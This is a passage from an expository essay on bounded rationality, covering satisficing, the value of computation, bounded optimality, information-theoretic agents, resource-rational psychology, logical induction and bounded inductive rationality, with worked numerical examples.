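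The standard model for probabilities is a *Bayesian network*, which saves space by recording only which facts depend directly on which others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of search problems for which no efficient method is known. To see why, take a logical formula and build a network in which a fair coin toss sets each variable and a final node represents whether the formula is true. The probability of "true" at that node is above zero exactly when some combination of values satisfies the formula, and determining whether such a combination exists is one of those search problems.

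How hard it is to plan depends on what the agent can see. An agent can plan efficiently if it always observes the current state of the world and knows how likely each action is to lead to each next state. But *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) notes that there is no efficient exact method if the agent sees the state only partly. It cites a 1987 paper by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis, who showed that planning a limited number of steps ahead in such a world is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

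These theorems concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier. But they apply to any general method of finding the best option, whether or not it calculates expected utilities. An agent that always chose the best option quickly, by habit or instinct, would still be solving the same hard problems.

### Searching for something good enough

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), found no evidence that people perform the computations of expected utility theory in complex situations. He proposed that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and look for an option that leads only to satisfactory ones. This came to be known as *satisficing*.

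Simon's example is someone selling a house who will accept $15,000 or more. This rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better. Simon defended it by pointing out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or reject each one before seeing the next. Accepting any option that is good enough can also save a great deal of work. He estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions, he analysed two such games with fewer than 100 variations each.

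We can work out how demanding a searcher should be if we know what the search is like. Suppose the value of each option is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, looking at an option costs 0.02, and the agent can go back to the best option it has seen, which has value x. The next option is better with probability 1 − x, and if it is better, the improvement averages (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from one more look is therefore

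(1 − x) · (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2.

The agent should continue while this exceeds 0.02, that is, while x is below 0.8. Once x reaches 0.8, no further look is worthwhile, because x cannot fall.

| Accept any option worth at least | Average number of looks | Average value found | Value less cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
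| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

The derivation leaves out the effort of calculating the threshold. If finding the threshold of 0.8 takes as much effort as five looks, that effort takes away 0.10 and leaves the agent with 0.70. An agent that guessed a threshold of 0.5 would do slightly better.

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft of the later paper, suggests that people raise their standard when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. They can do this without knowing the range of options or the cost of searching, but the standard isn't guaranteed to settle near the best level.

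### The value of computation

The same reasoning can guide thinking in general. I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program should choose what to analyse by how much the analysis was likely to improve its move. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published a general theory based on this idea. They treated each computation as an action that takes time and changes the agent's beliefs.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

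To calculate this value exactly, the agent must consider every later computation it might perform. A simpler version assumes that it will act immediately after the next one. If r ranges over the possible results of a computation c and a over the available acts, the one-step value is

V₁(c) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c).

The first term is never smaller than the second, by the same reasoning as in Good's theorem on free evidence. So thinking can reduce the one-step value only through its cost.

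The one-step rule, which stops as soon as no computation has a positive one-step value, can stop too early. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) describes a model where this happens. Suppose option A is worth 0.7, and option B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate B repeatedly. Each simulation lowers its payoff by 0.005 and succeeds with a probability equal to B's value.

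- At first, the agent's estimate of B is 0.5, so it would choose A.
- After one success, the estimate rises to 2/3, which is still below 0.7. After one failure, it falls to 1/3. A single simulation therefore cannot change the choice, and its one-step value is −0.005.
- After two successes, the estimate is 3/4, and the agent would choose B. The probability of two successes is ½ · ⅔ = ⅓.

Suppose the agent simulates B once, and simulates it again only if the first attempt succeeds. The expected gain is ⅓ · (0.75 − 0.70), or about 0.0167. The plan uses 1.5 simulations on average, which lowers expected utility by 0.0075. Thinking further is therefore worthwhile, although the agent would stop under the one-step rule.

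Hay and colleagues prove that the rule can err only by stopping too early, because whenever it recommends a computation, the best policy continues too. They also prove an upper limit on how much thinking can be worthwhile. Learning B's exact value would gain an agent (1 − 0.7)²/2 = 0.045 on average, so the best policy uses at most 0.045/0.005 = 9 simulations on average.

On a particular occasion, however, an agent may rationally spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose A is worth ½ and B is equally likely to be worth ⅓ or ⅔. Knowing B's value before choosing would be worth 1/12, or about 0.083. If each simulation costs 0.005, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. About once in 650 decisions, these numbers will still be equal after 16 simulations, and the agent will run at least 18, at a cost of at least 0.09. It continues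 because it can't recover the money already spent, and the next few simulations are still worth their cost.

The value of a computation also differs from the amount of information it provides. Suppose someone is choosing between two similar flats and has all the documents on her desk. She can read the price lists, which will show which flat is £1 cheaper, or the survey of the flat she prefers, which has a 1% chance of revealing a fault that would cost her £10,000. If each flat is equally likely to be cheaper, the price lists provide one bit of information and are worth 50p. The survey provides only about 0.08 bits, but it is worth £100 because she could take the other flat instead. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that an agent that always seeks the most information may choose computations worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one available. The two measures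 coincide when the agent's task is to state probabilities and it is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

Even the rough one-step version can be useful. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), show that the one-step assumption is untenable in general. Yet their Othello program, which relied on that assumption, soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

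All these calculations assume that an agent can be unsure of the result of a calculation, but the ordinary laws of probability require the agent to be certain of everything its beliefs imply.

### The regress of deliberation

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the agent may need to decide whether the estimate is worth making. That decision takes thought too, and so on without end. The problem also tends to get harder at each level. Tuisov notes that allocating computation optimally is generally as hard as the original search.

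An agent can end the regress by using a rule for when to stop thinking, such as the one-step rule, without evaluating the rule each time. The agent could have reasons for adopting the rule, perhaps because it has worked well before, without repeating them in every decision. Someone can also work out a rule once and let the agent use it many times. Tuisov gives an example from route-finding, where a widely used method ranks unfinished routes by the distance covered so far plus a multiple of the estimated distance remaining. Under certain assumptions about the errors in those estimates, this ranking picks out the computation with the highest approximate value, so a program can follow it without calculating any values of computation.

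Habits and intentions help people in a similar way. In *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz observes that someone who has decided to go to the shop doesn't reconsider at every step. If people place some value on carrying out their plans, carrying on will usually maximise their expected utility. A resolute agent therefore has a practical reason to keep to its plan, because reconsidering takes time and effort. But this reason doesn't apply to a resolute agent that has already noticed, without spending any time or effort, that it would now prefer something else.

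Ortega and colleagues end the regress by removing the decision to stop. Their agent looks for the best option, without considering the resources that thinking uses, until something interrupts it. It then acts on the best answer it has so far. An observer may describe the result as a compromise between the quality of the answer and the resources used to find it, but the agent never calculated that compromise. This describes a chess player whose clock runs out reasonably well, but is less helpful to someone who has no deadline and must choose when to stop.

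### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that the regress arises because theorists have looked for the best action, or the best series of computations, for each decision. Perhaps no real machine can produce either in time. They propose looking instead for the best program the machine can run.

Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs that it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments, including the effects of any delay. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it has the highest value among all programs in L_M:

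l* = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E).

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. If it plays chess under tournament rules against a given population of grandmasters, at least one of those programs has the highest expected score. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists in this setting, even though a perfectly rational one may not.

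Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program in simple cases. Suppose a machine has two procedures for making a decision. The quick one takes 1 second and gives an answer worth 0.5 on average, and the careful one takes 4 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.8.

- If there is a deadline after 3 seconds, the best program runs the quick procedure, because the careful one would not finish.
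- If there is no deadline but each second costs 0.05, the careful procedure is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60 and the quick one 0.45. If each second costs 0.15, the quick procedure is better, by 0.35 to 0.20.
- If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, the quick procedure alone is worth 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, and the careful one alone 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48. Running the quick procedure and then the careful one is worth 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.60.

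In the last case, the machine gives whatever answer it has when the deadline arrives, so it helps to have a rough answer ready. Russell and Subramanian found a similar advantage in a simulated mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of procedures performed about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware.

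Finding the best program is unrealistic for complicated tasks, so they also define a weaker standard. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. The comparison uses each program's worst result across environments of the same complexity. The constant k must not depend on the complexity, so a program fails if it needs ever greater speedups to keep up as tasks become more complex.

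Under this standard, a single program can handle deadlines that its designer did not anticipate. It runs a program designed for a deadline of 1 second, then one for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. Suppose a rival program has to answer after t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t. Because the deadlines double, the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t seconds in total. A machine four times faster can therefore finish them within t seconds, and its answer will be at least as good as the rival's.

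The designer has to supply the utility function, the set of environments and their probabilities, and must also find the program. Bounded optimality therefore moves the need for a utility function and a prior from the agent to whoever evaluates it. Finding the program may be harder than any decision the agent will face. The designer can spend more time on it, since one program serves for many decisions, but may still fail. Russell and Subramanian prove that learning from experience can produce a nearly optimal program for their simple machines, but acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve for a larger range of programs.

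Bounded optimality also gives little guidance to an agent in the middle of a decision. The best program overall may play a terrible move in some rare position, because the memory needed to correct it is more useful elsewhere. It seems right to judge the program well designed despite that move. But if a player notices that the move is bad before making it, it would be strange to tell her that she should make it anyway.

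### A price on departing from a default

Ortega and colleagues' theory represents limited thinking without describing a particular machine. The agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without thinking. Deliberation replaces Q with a new policy P. The agent maximises

Σₓ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is the expected utility of the new policy. The second, known as relative entropy, measures how far P departs from Q, and 1/α is the price of each unit of departure. The best policy is

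P(x) = Q(x) · exp(α · U(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent multiplies the default probability of each option by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility.

Suppose option A has a utility of 1 and option B a utility of 0, but the agent chooses A by default only 20% of the time. With α = 2, the weight of A is 0.2 · e², or about 1.478, and the weight of B is 0.8. The agent therefore chooses A with probability 1.478/2.278, or about 0.65.

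| α | Probability of choosing A | Cost of departing from default | Expected utility less cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

As α grows, the agent approaches an expected-utility maximiser and almost always chooses A. At α = 0, it keeps its default. With α = 2, deliberating enough to always choose A would subtract ½ · log 5, or about 0.80, from its utility and leave only 0.20, which is slightly worse than not deliberating at all.

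The agent can follow the best policy without evaluating the formula. It draws an option at random from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp(α · (U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. With α = 2, it always accepts A and accepts B with probability e⁻², or about 0.135. It needs about 3.2 draws on average and chooses A 65% of the time, which matches the formula. This is a form of satisficing in which the standard varies at random. The number of draws depends on how common good options are under the default policy, not on how many options there are, so the method works even when the agent can't examine every option.

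It is less clear that relative entropy measures the effort of thinking. Suppose someone spends a week checking a proof and concludes that her first guess was right. If she would have acted on that guess by default, her policy hasn't changed and the formula gives a value of zero. The measure suits a long calculation less well than random search, where finding a rarer option takes more draws. The theory also doesn't determine α or the default policy. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number can represent all the agent's limitations, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to interpret the quantities involved.

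### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use these ideas to explain how people think. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a method for doing so. The researcher identifies the problem that a mental process solves, lists the operations the mind could use and the resources each one uses, and works out which strategy makes the best use of those resources. The researcher then compares it with what people do and revises the assumptions if they don't match. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) uses the same framework as the value of computation to represent people's strategies as rules for choosing the next computation based on current beliefs.

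An apparent bias may be sensible once the time spent thinking is taken into account. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting a suggested number tend to stop too close to that number. Each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, so it can be reasonable to stop before removing the whole error.

*One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum, examines how many possibilities a person should imagine before acting. They assume that people don't know their probabilities directly but can sample from them, as when a driver imagines one way the traffic might develop. They find that when sampling takes time, the best policy can be to decide from very few samples, often just one.

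A simple case shows why. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and the person's probability for the first answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who could consult this probability directly would choose the more likely answer and be right 75% of the time. Someone who draws an odd number of samples, k, and goes with the majority is right with probability

¾ − 1/(4(k + 2)).

| Samples | Chance of being right |
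|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70.0% |
| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75.0% |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. If the person faces many such decisions in a row and wants the most correct answers per hour, one sample is best when carrying out a decision takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. If carrying it out takes longer, extra samples add relatively little to the total time and become worthwhile. If it takes less time, guessing gives more correct answers per hour.

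The result assumes that the agent can draw samples from the right probabilities. This can be as hard as calculating the probabilities, in which case the agent may be unable to draw even one sample. The best number of samples also depends on the stakes. Taking three samples instead of one raises the chance of being right by only 3.3 percentage points, but a surgeon should take the extra time if a mistake would be fatal.

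A broader criticism is that a researcher who can choose the operations, the time and effort each one takes, and the goal may be able to make almost any behaviour look optimal. Redescribing outcomes creates the same problem for expected utility theory, and the remedy is the same. The researcher needs independent evidence, such as a measurement of how long an operation takes in one task, which can then be used to predict behaviour in another. Even then, a good fit shows only that people's strategies suit the assumed time and effort. It doesn't explain how people found those strategies, which may have required a long period of learning or evolution.

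### Is this expected-utility maximisation one level up?

A defender of expected utility theory can reply that all of this fits within the theory. If thinking has a cost C(x), we can define a new utility U′(x) = U(x) − C(x) and tell the agent to maximise that. Ortega and colleagues make the same point when criticising attempts to solve the problem by reasoning about the cost of reasoning. Maximising U′ again requires a perfectly rational agent, and it has costs that U′ leaves out.

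The reply is correct about the value of computation. An agent that follows the full theory has a utility function, a prior over the results of its computations and a rule to maximise expected utility. The agent also assumes that applying this rule takes no computation, which is one of the assumptions the theory was meant to replace.

Bounded optimality also uses expected utility, but as a standard for comparing programs. The agent running the best program need not have preferences that satisfy the axioms. For example, suppose a machine accepts the first option worth at least 0.8. Given one option worth 0.85 and another worth 0.95, it takes whichever it sees first, so no ranking of the two describes its choices in both orders. This does not expose the machine to a money pump, because it has no information that a better option is coming. But someone who controls the order can influence what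 it chooses, and a program that guarded against this by always looking further would do worse on average.

The information-theoretic agent departs further from expected utility theory. With α = 2, it values its mixture of A and B at 0.41, but always choosing A at 0.20 and always choosing B at −0.11. An expected-utility maximiser never ranks a lottery above both of its prizes. Subtracting a penalty from the utility of each outcome would not remove the difference, because the penalty depends on all the agent's choice probabilities, not just on the option it ends up with.

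So the objection shows that a designer or critic can still use expected utility to judge how an agent thinks, but not that the agent must maximise expected utility in each choice. An agent with limited time will often do better if it doesn't try to.

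## When an agent does not know what its own beliefs imply

An agent can estimate the value of a computation only if it is unsure of the result, but the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. They also require an agent to be at least as confident in each consequence of a claim as in the claim. An agent that meets these requirements is *logically omniscient*, so it never has to work out what its beliefs imply.

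### A bet on a digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) discusses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The rules of arithmetic determine whether this is true, so an agent that obeys the laws of probability must give it a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who hasn't done the calculation and gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10% therefore breaks these laws, whatever the digit is.

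Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the digit is 7, and the agent values money linearly. Before the calculation it would value the ticket at $10, and afterwards at either $0 or $100. Probability theory requires the agent to value the ticket at the later price even before the calculation. If the digit isn't 7, the ticket pays nothing in every possible state, so in Savage's theory paying $10 for it is the same act as throwing $10 away. If the digit is 7, selling the ticket for $10 loses $90 in every possible state.

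A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Philosophers argue for the laws of probability by showing that an agent who breaks those laws will accept a Dutch book. But here the loss shows only that the bookmaker has done a calculation that the agent has not.

The agent's 10% also helps it decide whether to calculate. Suppose the ticket costs $12. If the agent doesn't calculate, it will refuse the ticket. If it calculates first, it has a 10% chance of finding that the digit is 7 and gaining $88, so the calculation is worth doing if it costs less than $8.80. A logically omniscient agent would already know the result, so it would gain nothing from the calculation. An agent that has to decide whether to calculate therefore needs probabilities that break the laws of probability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, makes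 the general point that estimates produced with limited computation can't be expected to obey these laws, since obeying them takes computation.

Logical omniscience is a poor guide to what to do about the ticket, even if one defends it as an ideal that real agents fall short of, as they do of other ideals. Savage noticed in 1967 that anyone who wanted to comply with his theory would have to work out the digit before betting on it, even if the work cost more than the prize.

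### Early responses

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard. An agent's bets should not lose in every state that the agent *considers* possible, and it may consider a state possible until it knows otherwise. The agent may therefore price the ticket at $10 until it does the calculation, because until then it doesn't know which nine of the ten digits are impossible. Likewise, it only has to be at least as confident of B as of A once it knows that A implies B.

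This explains why the agent isn't irrational, but doesn't help it much in choosing a price. If it knows only that exactly one digit is correct, its ten probabilities must add up to 1, but it could still give 7 a probability of 91% and each other digit 1% for no reason.

Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), showed that logical omniscience also distorts learning from experience. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1. If T is the theory and e the anomaly, Bayes' theorem gives

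P(T | e) = P(T) · P(e | T) / P(e) = P(T) · 1 / 1 = P(T),

and the anomaly cannot support the theory. Garber's explanation is that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that T entails e. A logically omniscient scientist could never make such a discovery.

Garber therefore treats "T entails e" as a fact that the agent can learn like any other. Suppose a scientist gives the theory a probability of 20%. She thinks that a true theory would have a 60% chance of entailing the anomaly and a false one a 10% chance. When she finds that it does, her probability for the theory rises to

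(0.2 · 0.6) / (0.2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.1) = 0.6.

To allow such probabilities, Garber treats "T entails e" as a single unit with no internal structure, so the laws of probability don't settle whether it is true. But the agent must still know all the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Garber's account also doesn't explain where the 60% and 10% come from. It allows the scientist to have them the other way round, in which case the same discovery would make her less confident in the theory.

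The economist Barton Lipman started from preferences, as Savage did. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, Lipman (1999) derives the agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, and derives the states from them too. Some of these states may be logically impossible. An agent that pays $10 for the ticket could be maximising expected utility over ten equally likely states, one for each digit, even though nine of them contradict arithmetic. In an earlier paper, *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, Lipman says that this approach gives the agent's logic the same basis as its utility function.

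The representation exists under very weak conditions, so it applies widely but rules out little. It can describe the agent that gives 7 a probability of 91% as easily as the one that gives it 10%. It also describes the agent's beliefs at one time without explaining how they should change as the agent thinks. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, proves a similar theorem for agents with incoherent beliefs, but doubts that we could ever learn everything about belief from preferences. Preferences show what beliefs lead an agent to do, but not how beliefs respond to perception and reasoning.

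### Logical induction: beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* offers a standard for beliefs about logic that an agent revises as it thinks. Imagine that each day the agent publishes a price for a share in each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell at the published price. A price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems. For example, by day n it might have found every theorem of arithmetic whose proof is at most n characters long.

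A *trader* is a strategy for deciding how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, based on prices up to and including that day's. It is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An efficient trader can compare the prices of related sentences or look for patterns in which sentences have turned out true, but it can't do calculations that take exponentially long.

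We measure a trader's success by valuing its shares and cash under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these valuations have a lower limit but no upper limit as time goes on.

Suppose the agent always prices a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the most the trader could have lost by then is the $4.50 it paid for nine shares. From then on every share is certain to be worth $1, so by day 100 the trader has gained $50. Its gains keep growing, so it exploits the market.

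A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If someone then proves "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 together, even if neither A nor B has a proof. If the agent kept offering those prices, this trader would exploit it too.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a *logical inductor* as a market that no efficient trader exploits. This condition is a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. A bookmaker who has worked out the 87,653rd digit of π can still win some money from a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can keep winning forever at limited risk.

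### How the prices are set

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer could produce such a market by following these steps each day:

1. List the efficient traders. Each is a program with a time limit, so a computer can go through all the combinations, adding one more each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down its trades so that it cannot lose more than that. Every trader appears many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
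3. Combine them into one large trader, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. Find prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

To see how the last step works, consider a single sentence with price p and only two traders. The first buys 0.8 − p shares and the second 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. If their weights are ½ and ¼, the combined trader buys

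½ · (0.8 − p) + ¼ · (0.2 − p) = 0.45 − 0.75p

shares. At a price of 60 cents this is zero, because the first trader's purchases cancel the second's sales.

With many sentences, the computer looks for prices that would stay the same if it raised the price of everything the combined trader buys and lowered the price of everything the trader sells, keeping each price between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At these prices, the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit whatever turns out to be true. The computer only approximates these prices, but closely enough that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

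Brouwer's theorem requires trades to change continuously with prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could profit at every price by buying a share below 50 cents and selling one at 50 cents or above. But a trader whose trades change continuously can't switch from buying to selling without doing neither at some price.

No efficient trader exploits the market, because the combined trader never gains more than $1. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can't lose more than that. If one of its members made unlimited gains, the others' losses could not cancel them, and the combined trader would make unlimited gains too.

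### What a logical inductor learns

Suppose an efficient program writes out one provable sentence a day. It is a theorem that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Otherwise, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was below, say, 99 cents, wait for the proof, make at least a cent, and repeat this forever.

For example, suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but takes much longer for larger inputs, and there is no general proof that it will never print anything else. By day n, a logical inductor learns to be nearly certain that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n, perhaps centuries before anyone could finish running it. It never becomes certain that this holds for every input, because its probability for a sentence without a proof stays below 1 even in the limit. A logical inductor becomes consistent in the limit,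 and no method that a computer can carry out can do that and also approach certainty about every true generalisation as it sees more instances.

Another theorem covers sentences with no useful pattern. Suppose a fixed fraction of a series of sentences is true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a part of the series where the fraction is different. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches that fraction as n grows.

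To apply this to π, Garrabrant and colleagues choose digits at positions that grow so fast that nobody could calculate the nth chosen digit by day n. They set the positions with the Ackermann function, whose first three values are 3, 7 and 61, and whose fourth is far too long to write out. If these digits are as unpredictable as they seem, a logical inductor learns to give "the nth of these digits is a 7" a probability of about 10%. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each sentence and have to pay out $1 on only about a tenth of them, gaining 10 cents a share on average. If it stayed at 5 cents, a trader could gain by buying. When someone calculates a digit, the price of its sentence moves to $0 or $1.

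So logical induction gives a reason, missing from Hacking's account, to price the $100 ticket near $10 rather than $91. But this reason applies to a long series of tickets, not to any particular one.

### What it gives up

The theorems describe what happens eventually, but give no useful limit on how long it takes. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because one day's mistakes give a trader only a finite profit. An agent that has to bet on day 23 therefore cannot rely on the criterion.

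The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test a list of prices, it has to calculate the value of the combined trades under every combination of "true" and "false" for the sentences involved. A hundred sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of lists. *ARCHES* adds that the theory doesn't give effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks, or upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited computation can achieve.

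Good beliefs also don't guarantee good decisions. A logical inductor doesn't prioritise the sentences that matter for a choice. It can also have false beliefs about what would happen if the agent took an option it never takes. Suppose an agent can take an envelope containing $5 or one containing $10, but believes that taking the second would get it nothing. It therefore always takes the first. If the agent is a computer program, "this program takes the second envelope" is then a logical falsehood, so it implies every statement, including that the program gets nothing. Bets on what would happen if it took the second envelope never pay out, so no trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

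### Hypotheses about which choices pay

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid this problem by judging an agent by its choices and the rewards they bring. In each of an endless series of decisions, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is an efficient program that recommends an option for each decision and predicts the reward for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations bring the high rewards they predict.

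We can state this as two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its recommendations often enough for its total shortfall to grow without limit.

Coverage prevents the agent from ignoring an attractive hypothesis without testing it, and the ban on overestimation keeps it from dismissing good hypotheses by always claiming to expect something better.

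An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has an account and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

Suppose the $5 envelope gives a reward of 0.5 and the $10 envelope gives a reward of 1. For each envelope, one hypothesis recommends it and promises the correct reward. In round t, the hypothesis for the $5 envelope receives an allowance of 1/(2t), and the hypothesis for the $10 envelope receives 1/(4t).

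| Round | Bid for the $5 envelope | Bid for the $10 envelope | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | $5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | $5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.46 | $5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 | $10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | $10 |

The second hypothesis has saved enough to win the fourth round. It pays 0.52 and receives 1, so it can bid its full promise in every later round. The agent takes the $10 envelope from then on.

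The same method works for an infinite list of hypotheses if the kth receives an allowance of 1/(2ᵏ · t) in round t. Over a million rounds, the allowances add up to only about 14. Since no account can fall below zero, the winning bids can't exceed the rewards by more than about 14 in total, which is a tiny amount per round. So the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run.

The auction also ensures coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must have too little money to bid its full promise, or it would have won. But its allowances add up without limit over time, so if it has too little money infinitely often, it must have lost an unlimited amount by winning auctions and earning back less than it paid.

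The agent can therefore take advantage of any guarantee that an efficient program can find. If the rewards a hypothesis promises always arrive, the hypothesis has no shortfall, so by coverage it can promise more than the agent's estimate only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the promises, and the agent's rewards must match its estimates on average. So in the long run, the agent earns on average at least as much as the hypothesis promised, without needing a probability for any digit of π.

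Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, a game-theoretic result about which outcomes players can settle on. It shows that agents of this kind can converge to outcomes that give each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. Refusing guarantees at least 0.3, so neither agent can average less than that in the long run, but they may settle on cooperating for 0.7 each. This can happen if they test refusal in the same rounds. Each test then yields only 0.3, so a hypothesis that predicts more from refusing keeps losing money. The theorem doesn't predict cooperation, however, because the agents may also settle on many other outcomes.

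Like logical induction, the theory does not guarantee anything about any single decision. The need to test hypotheses can also be dangerous. If a hypothesis recommends drinking from an unlabelled bottle and predicts the highest possible reward, an agent with a lower estimate has to test that recommendation repeatedly. Learning this way is reasonable only if the agent can survive its mistakes.

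## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent could know everything its beliefs imply and still overlook a possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep digging up the plants by hand. She considers two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. It hasn't occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so her calculation leaves out that risk however carefully she does it. The example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did destroy the cactus. Some other species that Australians introduced to control pests did a lot of damage.

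### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage used the proverbs "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it" to explain why people make decisions in small worlds rather than in the grand world. He thought that anyone who took the first proverb to its logical extreme could not even plan a picnic.

In Savage's best-known example, someone making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The small world has two states, one where the sixth egg is good and one where it is rotten. Each stands for many grand-world states, which differ in the weather, the guests' allergies and everything else that might matter. The outcomes are simplified too. A six-egg omelette is an outcome in the small world, but in the grand world it is a gamble, because its value depends on who comes to dinner.

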